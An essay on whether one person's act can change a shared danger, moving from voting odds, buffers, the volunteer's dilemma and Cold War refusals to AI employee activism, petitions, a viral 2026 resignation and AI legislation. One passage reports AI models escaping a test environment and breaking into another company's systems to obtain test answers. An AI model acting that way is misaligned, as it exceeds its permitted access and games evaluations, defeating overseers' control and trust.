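The limits depend on that single peak. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, imagine that about 4 per cent of voters will do whatever a guru tells them. The favourite will get about 52 per cent if the guru stays loyal and about 48 per cent if the guru changes his mind, but hardly ever 50. Polls that miss a whole section of the public have the same effect. These situations are realistic, but Liron and Enoch don't know how common they are. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability*, welcomed Ord's rule but told a reader that one over the number of voters is not a lower bound in California, where reasonable forecasts put the chance of a tied presidential vote far below one in 20 million. Ord's formula allows for this,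 since the underdog's chances there are tiny.

One in a million is a fair estimate of the chance that Maria's signature will be decisive if nobody can tell whether the petition will reach its target. If closing the plant is worth $50 to each of a million people, her signature has an expected value of $50 to the region and a two-hundredth of a cent to her. Olson is therefore right that she has no selfish reason to sign, though she may have a good unselfish one, as Parfit argues. But if similar petitions have never gathered more than 50,000 names, her chance is much smaller, and she would probably do more good by working on something else or by finding out why people don't sign.

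### Slack in the system

Kagan's customer assumed that she had one chance in 25 of triggering an order for 25 chickens. Budolfson (2018) objects in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know enough about a system to see that the chance is much lower. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest. He will print 25,000 the next month only if he sells more than 18,000. Sales will almost certainly stay well below that threshold, so one customer's purchase has practically no effect. By Kagan's reasoning, she might think it adds one shirt on average, because she has one chance in 5,000 of triggering 5,000 extra shirts.

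Budolfson thinks that farms, wholesalers and shops all have buffers of this kind, though smaller ones. He says the buffers' reliability matters more than their size. If a supermarket always sells some expired meat as dog food, selling one more steak may only mean that one less steak becomes dog food. In that case, one shopper's expected effect could be almost zero, even though all shoppers together have a large effect.

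He is right that the average effect of everybody's acts needn't equal the expected effect of one more act. How much this reduces the value of a single act depends on how sure one can be of the buffer. Suppose the T-shirt buyer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a craze has pushed this month's sales to between 16,000 and 20,000, with every number in that range equally likely. Her chance of being the decisive buyer is then about one in 400,000, and her purchase adds an eightieth of a shirt on average. That is far below one, but if the harm were large enough, an eightieth of it would still be worth avoiding.

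Buffers also cost money. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman argued in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2019) that farms and shops in competitive markets track their sales closely and can't afford to waste much. If a shop throws away more meat than usual for several weeks, it will order less, and one unsold steak makes that slightly more likely. Budolfson's claim that switching off the lights has essentially no expected effect on power generation looks especially doubtful, because a grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Even if the controls don't respond to very small changes, demand is always drifting up and down, so a small reduction will sometimes trigger a cut in output.

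His objection is stronger where a threshold is far away and fixed. A government that ignores every petition with fewer than a million names will ignore one with 40,000. No comparable buffer keeps a car's carbon dioxide out of the air. Each litre of petrol a driver burns adds some, though it remains hard to say whom that litre will harm.

### Helping without making a difference

Some harms seem to have no threshold. Parfit imagined a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in the desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. These people can pour their water into a cart, which will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. But if everyone reasons that her pint makes no difference and keeps it, the men get nothing.

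Parfit replied that a pain can become slightly less bad without the sufferer noticing. Otherwise, he argued, increasing the water from 100 pints to 101 would do no good, nor would each further pint, so a full pint for each man would relieve his thirst no better than a tenth of a pint. Kagan found it hard to believe that pain can differ imperceptibly. He held that these cases must also contain triggers, points at which one more pint makes a noticeable difference, so the usual calculation of expected value applies.

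The philosopher Julia Nefsky rejects an assumption that both of them share. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) says that an act can help to bring about a result even if it makes no difference to it. She asks instead whether the act is superfluous. In a 2017 paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, she proposed that an act is not superfluous if, at the time the person acts, the group might still fail partly because too few people do the same. A pint helps when the cart is half empty and nobody knows who else will come, but not when the cart is already overflowing.

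Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that weaker reasons to contribute, such as participation or solidarity, are not enough. Suppose we tell a woman with a pint of water that by pouring it she would be doing her part in a joint rescue. If she suspects that her pint is useless to the rescue, she has no reason to call pouring it "her part". We could tell her instead that pouring expresses solidarity with the men, but she could express that without giving up her water, for example by holding up a banner.

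This fits how people talk about shared work. A volunteer who fills sandbags all night will say she helped save the village, although the wall would have held without her forty bags. It also explains how Maria's position differs from that of someone who signs after the government has agreed to close the plant. But Nefsky's test gives no way to compare acts that help. Suppose the woman with the pint finds a man dying of thirst beside the cart. Giving him the whole pint would do far more good than giving a drop to each of a thousand men whose lives are not at risk, but under Nefsky's test both acts simply count as helping. *What Is the Point of Helping?* is the title of a reply to Nefsky, and it is a fair question. If the thousand men would suffer exactly as much without the woman's pint, it is hard to say why pouring it matters more than drinking it.

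Expected value is therefore the more useful guide for a worried person with one free evening, when she can estimate it even roughly. When she can't, a quick check is Nefsky's question of whether the effort could still fail for lack of people like her. That question may also be closer to what people need to hear, because the message that most consistently raised Americans' climate advocacy was that acting together works.

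### When one volunteer is enough

If Maria signs a petition, it may still fail because too few others sign. But when a single act would protect everyone, like the call to the fire brigade, each person can hope that somebody else will do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

Suppose n people each get a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses c, which is less than b, and nobody can see what the others are doing. If one person were certain to act, the rest would do nothing, but people in the same position have no way to settle who that person will be. Diekmann therefore looked for a probability of acting that nobody would have a reason to change if everyone used it. Let q be the probability that a person does nothing.

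- Someone who acts gets b − c for certain.
- Someone who waits gets b unless all n − 1 others also wait, so she can expect b × (1 − q^(n−1)).
- Neither choice is better than the other when these are equal, which gives q^(n−1) = c/b, or q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
- Nobody acts if all n people wait. The probability of this is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person, the results are as follows:

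| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| No limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 10% |

In this model, a person who knows she is alone will always act, because b is greater than c. As more people notice the danger, each becomes less likely to act, and this drop more than offsets the growth in numbers. The chance that nobody acts therefore rises, contrary to the popular idea that a danger is safe once everyone has noticed it. That chance levels off as the group grows, though, and stronger worry reduces it. If people come to fear the danger twice as much, so that b doubles and c/b falls to 0.05, the chance that nobody acts in a very large group halves to 5 per cent.

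Experiments have supported the prediction that each person is less likely to act in a larger group, but not the prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. Axel Franzen tested groups of 2 to 101 people in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (1995), with the cost of acting set at half the benefit. About 65 per cent of people volunteered in pairs, and roughly 20 to 35 per cent did in groups of seven or more. According to the theory, fewer than 1 per cent should have volunteered in a group of 101, and about half of such groups should have had no volunteer. When a fifth or more of people volunteer, a group that size is practically certain to have at least one volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith also found in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017) that people volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups ended up without a volunteer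 less often. They could explain this by assuming that people make some mistakes or have motives that the payoffs leave out, since even a slight tendency to volunteer for such reasons is enough to produce a volunteer in a large group.

In emergencies, too, each person is less likely to act when others are present, but the victim may be no less likely to get help. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the fit ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four. The other listeners were recordings, but if they had been real and had acted independently at the same rates, the victim's chance of getting help would have been about 85 per cent with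 one listener, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public quarrels and fights in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine cases out of ten, and this was more likely when more people were present.

An engineer who spots a flaw in a widely used program, and assumes that others have reported it, usually can't see whether they have, whereas a bystander to a fight can see whether anyone has stepped in. Her situation is therefore closer to the one Diekmann modeled. But she could easily check, or ask who is responsible. Diekmann's equations assume that everyone is interchangeable, which is no longer true once one person has the job, and the others then don't have to guess whether someone will act.

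### "People like me"

Another reason for a worried person to act may be that people like her will probably act too if she does. In the comments under Gelman's article, a reader argued that voting must be rational because the outcome would be worse if all rational people stayed at home. This argument assumes that one person's choice determines what everyone does. Gelman was not persuaded, and defended voting only for people who care about others and expect a close, important election.

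In a 1984 study, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found that people can treat their own decision to vote as a sign of what millions of fellow supporters will do. They asked students to imagine supporting one of two parties in a fictional country. Some students read that the election would depend on which party's supporters voted in greater numbers, and others read that voters who supported neither party would decide it. A single vote had the same negligible effect in both cases. Yet students in the first group were more willing to vote, and they thought their party was more likely to win if they voted than if they stayed home. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion.

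The same paper reports an experiment in which people held an arm in very cold water and were then told that a change in their tolerance after exercise was a sign of a strong or a weak heart. On the second try, most people's tolerance shifted in the direction that supposedly meant a long life, and most of them denied trying to shift it. Keeping an arm in cold water for a longer or shorter time can't strengthen the heart, so people evidently like to produce good signs even when doing so doesn't improve their health.

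Some philosophers think this reasoning has merit. Under evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, a person should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her act would bring about. The two theories recommend different choices in a prisoner's dilemma played against an exact copy of oneself. The copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so an evidential theorist cooperates and expects the better result. A causal theorist defects, because her choice doesn't affect the copy's and she gains by defecting whatever the copy does. In *An Evidential Decision Theory of Turnout* (1991), Robert Grafstein argued that the evidential view can make voting rational for someone who takes her own choice as evidence about similar people.

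How much Maria can learn about the others from her own choice depends on what she already knows. Suppose she treats herself as a random member of the million and knows nothing about the rest. A standard rule for learning from a sample then implies that she should expect two-thirds of the others to sign if she decides to sign, and one-third if she decides not to. But if she already has as much evidence as a random sample of 1,000 people would give her, her decision shifts her estimate by only about a thousandth, or 1,000 signatures out of a million. If her evidence is equivalent to a sample of a million people, the shift is a single signature. Even the figure of 1,000 is too high if she knew beforehand that she was inclined to sign, because her estimate would already reflect that inclination.

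For an evidential theorist, an extra 1,000 expected signatures may still be a strong reason to sign. A causal theorist will say that all of those people would have signed anyway. Philosophers have not settled this disagreement, and nobody has shown that a town of evidential reasoners would be safer in practice. But if everyone in the town reasoned this way, they would sign and get the plant closed, which they would not do if they all reasoned like Olson. Someone who doubts the evidential theory can still influence others by letting them see that she has signed.

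### Who else would have done it?

Most people have little influence on a shared danger because so many others also affect it. A few people have been in positions where one decision might have mattered enormously. To judge how much such a decision mattered, we need to know what someone else in the same position would have done.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to the surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said many years later that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. According to Orlov, Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him down. Popular accounts add that three officers had to agree to fire and that Arkhipov alone refused.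 Other veterans have questioned whether Savitsky seriously meant to use the torpedo, and it is unclear whose consent he needed or whether the United States would have answered one nuclear torpedo with a full-scale attack. If Orlov was right, Arkhipov was unusually hard to replace, because he belonged to the brigade's staff rather than the submarine's regular crew and could have sailed on one of the group's other three submarines.

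Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and that he didn't trust the new system. It turned out that sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and some experts doubt that war was close, because if he had passed the warning on as genuine, his commanders could have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing. But relations between the two countries were extremely tense, and the leaders would have had only minutes to decide. Petrov thought that another officer might have acted differently. He had trained as an engineer, while his colleagues were career soldiers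 who, he said, had been taught to give and obey orders.

If both men made a difference, they did so by refusing to do what the situation seemed to call for, and neither had to persuade a crowd. They were on duty mostly by luck. A navy or an air force can rely less on luck by giving such posts to cautious people and making it easy for them to say no.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat also refused, but the work went on without him. He had joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. The project tested its first bomb the following July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. There is no sign that his leaving delayed any of this.

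The effect of resigning from a dangerous project depends partly on how replaceable the person is. Suppose a researcher who does 10 units of work a year on such a project resigns, and her employer takes three months to find a successor, who works at a rate of 9 units a year. The project loses 3.25 units in the first year and 1 unit a year after that, rather than the full 10 units she did each year. If only one other person in the world has her skills, the loss may be far greater. A full estimate would also include what she does with her time instead and what her successor would otherwise have been doing.

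Rotblat's departure probably affected his colleagues at Los Alamos as little as it affected the schedule. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell the other scientists why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, and he really was. Historians disagree about how far conscience alone accounts for his decision, though people often call him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

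His later work is a better case for his importance. He helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. His admirers credit these meetings with helping to prepare the treaties that limited nuclear tests and missile defences. Sceptics can reply that governments had their own reasons for signing, and that other scientists would have started something similar. But it was much easier to find another physicist for Los Alamos in 1944 than to find someone with his history who would spend sixty years arguing against the bomb.

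## What employees, protesters and voters have changed about AI

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without telling his colleagues why. Employees who object to how their companies develop AI, by contrast, have usually published their reasons and asked others to join them. Campaigners and voters have also made demands. It is fairly easy to find out what each group asked for and what happened next, but much harder to tell whether it would have happened anyway.

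### From Project Maven to the call for a ban

In April 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The employees very probably caused this, because Google's managers had hoped for more military work. Google also gave up little revenue, since press reports put the initial value of the contract at about $9 million. Other companies took over the work, the Pentagon expanded Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. The employees changed their own company's conduct for several years but did little to slow the military use of AI.

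OpenAI's staff quickly got their way in November 2023, though their cause had little to do with reducing a danger. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Investors also wanted him back, but if the staff had left, the board would have had almost no company to run.

One employee can sometimes succeed with a narrow demand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported on these agreements that May, and within about a week OpenAI began releasing former employees from them. Piper's article and the documents she obtained mattered at least as much as Kokotajlo's refusal. It is hard to think of any other reason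 for OpenAI to change the rule that week.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the best-known petition on AI, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No company paused, and Musk founded a new AI company that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that a pause would have made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He also had a commercial reason to dislike the idea, since Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023.

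Governments took up the subject soon after the letter. The White House obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in July 2023, and Britain hosted an international summit in November. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the letter and GPT-4 about a week before it, so officials who had tried either one could have started paying attention without the letter.

In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. No government adopted the ban. Eleven months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with much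 the same aim. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described it as the more extreme alternative to what the industry was offering. The statement may have helped bring about the bill, but Sanders had already called in 2025 for a halt to building data centres.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, drew endorsements from organisations including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. Unions and churches can ask their members to ring a senator or turn up at a rally, whereas someone with only a list of signatures usually can't. Three of the endorsers, Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable, became partners in the national walkout that October.

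### The alarm of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test they were taking. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own models, and the two announcements came about a week apart, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

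Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the disclosures alarmed people because they gave a concrete example of AI escaping control. Psychologists would expect people who had dismissed that idea as science fiction to take later warnings more seriously. The incident also alarmed people inside the companies. Amodei names it as one of his two reasons for wanting slower development, and argues that more capable models behaving the same way could have caused a catastrophe.

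On 28 July, 1,171 employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon do much of the work of designing their successors and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems advance. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

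Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, so this was hardly a case of workers putting pressure on their bosses. It may have done more to change what the companies knew about each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement would help create common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, each party needs evidence like this about the others before it will cooperate.

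Six weeks later, it had achieved little. American regulation and international agreements on AI had mostly stalled for years, according to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), and they remained stalled until the second week of September. On 28 August, OpenAI started training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public model.

### Why Jacob Coxon's resignation spread

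Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

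The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News. By 13 September they had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts that at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which would give Leike about six million. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people saw each announcement than its view count.

Coxon's rank cannot explain why his warning drew more attention than earlier ones. Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, was one of the most famous scientists in the field. Their warnings were similar to his. Journalists have therefore pointed to what had changed since. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, mentions the Hugging Face incident and growing anxiety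 about data centres and jobs. Kahn adds that many people had used AI agents themselves, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the year's events had since dried out.

But *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in the same conditions, soon after the incident and with far more eminent names attached, and it did not spread as widely, so either something about Coxon's announcement also mattered or he was lucky. He wrote bluntly about people dying, whereas Nolan found the staff statement careful and slightly vague. Coxon had also given up his job, and he had support from colleagues who still had theirs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was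 correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that more senior employees were more concerned. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Hubinger's reply with making the warning hard for politicians to dismiss. A company can more easily hint that a departing employee is disgruntled than that its own head of alignment is.

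Lambert reports that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and suspects that he also asked advocacy groups to spread the word. Lambert doesn't think any of them foresaw the result. Coxon told ABC News (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026) that he had not hoped for a big response and that the moment must have been "ripe".

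These accounts give too little weight to luck. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some of them were divided into eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Very good songs seldom failed and very bad ones seldom succeeded, but which of the remaining songs became hits varied from group to group. If posts on X spread similarly, an equally convincing researcher could have resigned in the same week and reached only a small fraction of Coxon's audience.

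### Would the companies have called for a slowdown anyway?

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz records that Musk endorsed it about an hour later, Altman at 12:30 that afternoon and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening. If Coxon brought this about, one young researcher achieved in four days what more than 30,000 signatories failed to achieve in 2023. It is the strongest case so far for individual influence on AI.

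Some direct evidence supports this. Paddo quotes Amodei saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so he was plainly thinking about the resignation. Altman told *Fortune* on 11 September that he favoured a coordinated slowdown, three days after Coxon's posts but before Amodei's essay.

The leaders themselves give other explanations. Amodei says he became convinced "over the last few months", because of the July incident and because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. In a reply quoted in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the frontier*, Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". A 3,800-word plan that commits a company to letting outside evaluators work in its offices probably took more than four days to prepare. But chief executives have a reason to present a decision as their own judgment rather than a response to bad publicity.

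They also had other motives. Congressional elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A company in the lead may lose little from a rule that slows everyone down.

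The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that, given all the other pressures, the leaders had a fixed chance each week of making the same call without Coxon.

| Weekly chance without Coxon | Chance that the call falls within those four days by coincidence | Average wait without him |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | About a year |
| 10% | 6% | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 33% | 2 weeks |

If the call was already close, the timing could easily be a coincidence, and Coxon brought it forward by a couple of weeks at most. A coincidence is hard to believe if the call was a long way off, and he may then have brought it forward by months. This assumes that nothing else prompted both the resignation and the essay, which is doubtful because Coxon had seen the same summer's events from inside one of the companies.

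Dated documents would settle much of this. If an August draft of Amodei's essay already contained the plan, Coxon affected the essay's date and perhaps its tone. If the plan first appears on 9 September, he affected much more. Messages between the companies would show whether Altman and Hassabis had agreed to anything before Coxon posted, and a lawsuit or congressional subpoena might reveal them. Regular opinion polls could show whether public fear jumped after the July incident, the resignation or both.

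If the companies were mainly worried about the election, they should have lost interest after 3 November. But Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that month, proposing principles for AI legislation. This is slight evidence against the election being the main cause, though voters had just elected a different Congress, which gave him a new reason to talk about legislation.

The most likely explanation for now is that the summer's events made the leaders willing to call for a slowdown, and Coxon made it awkward for them to wait. His resignation might have been just one more in a series if the incident hadn't happened. The leaders would probably have said something similar without him, but later and with fewer people watching.

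### Three weeks in the Senate

Politicians reacted even faster than the companies. On 9 September Senator Chris Murphy urged people to read Coxon's warning. The next day *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. On 14 September John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). President Trump disagreed with him. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

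Some of this was under way before Coxon resigned. Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill on 3 September, five days earlier. The bipartisan talks evidently also began before his posts, because by 11 September Gold wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that senators were again arguing over how far the law should go. Coxon seems to have made politicians move faster and given them something to quote.

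The hurry did not last. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the time to pass anything before the election had essentially run out. By 29 September, the senators leading the talks, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that the parties still had not agreed on the bill.

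The coming election gave politicians a reason to be seen acting on a frightening subject, but they went home to campaign for it before they could pass a law. Being afraid also didn't help them agree on what the law should contain. Almost everyone in the talks may have wanted to prevent a catastrophe but disagreed about which companies to regulate, who should regulate them and whether states could still make their own rules.

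### Walkouts and marches

Protesters repeated the warning in public, along with many other complaints. On 17 September IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported a demonstration outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, where campaigners cited Hubinger's estimate. On 20 October activists walked out in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. The organiser, Irreplaceable, was a non-profit started that August, whose partners included nurses, climate campaigners and the Women's March. Outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counted about two dozen people, some with signs about water and data centres.

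Protests in Britain were larger but still modest. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that the campaign group PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November for a moratorium on advanced AI. Hundreds marched through central London on 5 December behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull The Plug, one of the groups behind the London march, lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage among its reasons in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, but does not mention extinction there. A broad list of grievances brings in more people, but a government could address most of these without slowing development of the most advanced systems.

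No government or company has visibly changed course because of these protests. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* recalls the million people who gathered in Central Park in 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, but the AI protests are still small by comparison.

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues used rainfall to measure the effects of the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places and not in others, more or less at random. Where the weather was dry, more people came, the local movement grew stronger, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, about 7 to 14 extra votes for each extra protester. If every site on 20 October had drawn as many people as San Francisco, 1,200 people would have taken part. At the Tea Party rate, they would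 have moved between 8,400 and 16,800 votes across the country, or a few hundred in each place. That could decide a close city council race, but rarely a seat in Congress.

### What voters did

Before the elections of 3 November, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, focusing mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Similar themes did best when researchers tested messages on the public. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027.

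The midterm results are weak evidence that voters want AI regulated. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news site Transformer found little sign that the issue of AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The party that holds the presidency usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other concerns.

Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules. The results show at least that candidates can win even when a rich industry opposes them, which other politicians will have noticed. They don't show that the issue won anyone a seat, because campaign groups often support people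 who are likely to win anyway, and a strong year for one party helps many of its candidates.

A ballot measure on a data centre is better evidence, since voters are deciding only that question. For ordinary races, researchers could compare candidates of the same party in similar districts who took different positions on AI. Even if they found no difference, AI could still have affected the law through the election. The senators who rushed to respond in September, eight weeks before anybody voted, were acting on what they thought voters might do.

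### State laws and the bills still pending

State governments have done more than Congress. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test the most powerful models for catastrophic risks. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn about such risks.

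The employees who wrote in 2024 lost, but they may have influenced the second bill, SB 53. A group of current and former staff had publicly asked for whistleblower protections that June, and SB 53 provides some. Newsom had other reasons to accept the bill. It demanded much less than the first, an expert group he had set up recommended similar measures, and Anthropic supported it. How well the law works is still unclear. Kahn notes that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it in September 2026.

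New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. California also passed a law in 2025 requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Parents whose children had died after long conversations with chatbots had campaigned for such rules. They described a specific harm and asked for a specific remedy, and the law passed within about a year of the first widely reported lawsuit.

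These laws have survived attempts in Washington to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal, championed by Cruz, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Many of the groups that want a federal safety law now insist that it set a minimum and let states go further.

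Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. According to The News International, the Cruz and Klobuchar proposal would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. It reported on 12 September that the two were already sponsoring the proposal with Thune, but Cruz's remarks at the end of the month show that they had not agreed on a bill. He said his committee could take it up only between the election and the new Congress. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

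On 23 November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman asking how many more engineers would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry. Any federal bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The same is true of state bills in California, where the two-year session ended on 30 November, and in New York, where it ends with the year.

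The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication about AI, thinks strong legislation is much more likely than it was before the election. A law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

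## When fear of a common loss makes groups cooperate

The senators who discussed AI safety in September 2026 also disagreed about what a law should contain, so their failed talks are weak evidence of what fear of a common loss does by itself. Experimenters can isolate the effect of this fear by giving a group of people money, threatening to take it away, and telling them what it would cost to prevent the loss.

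### Six players and a target of 120 euros

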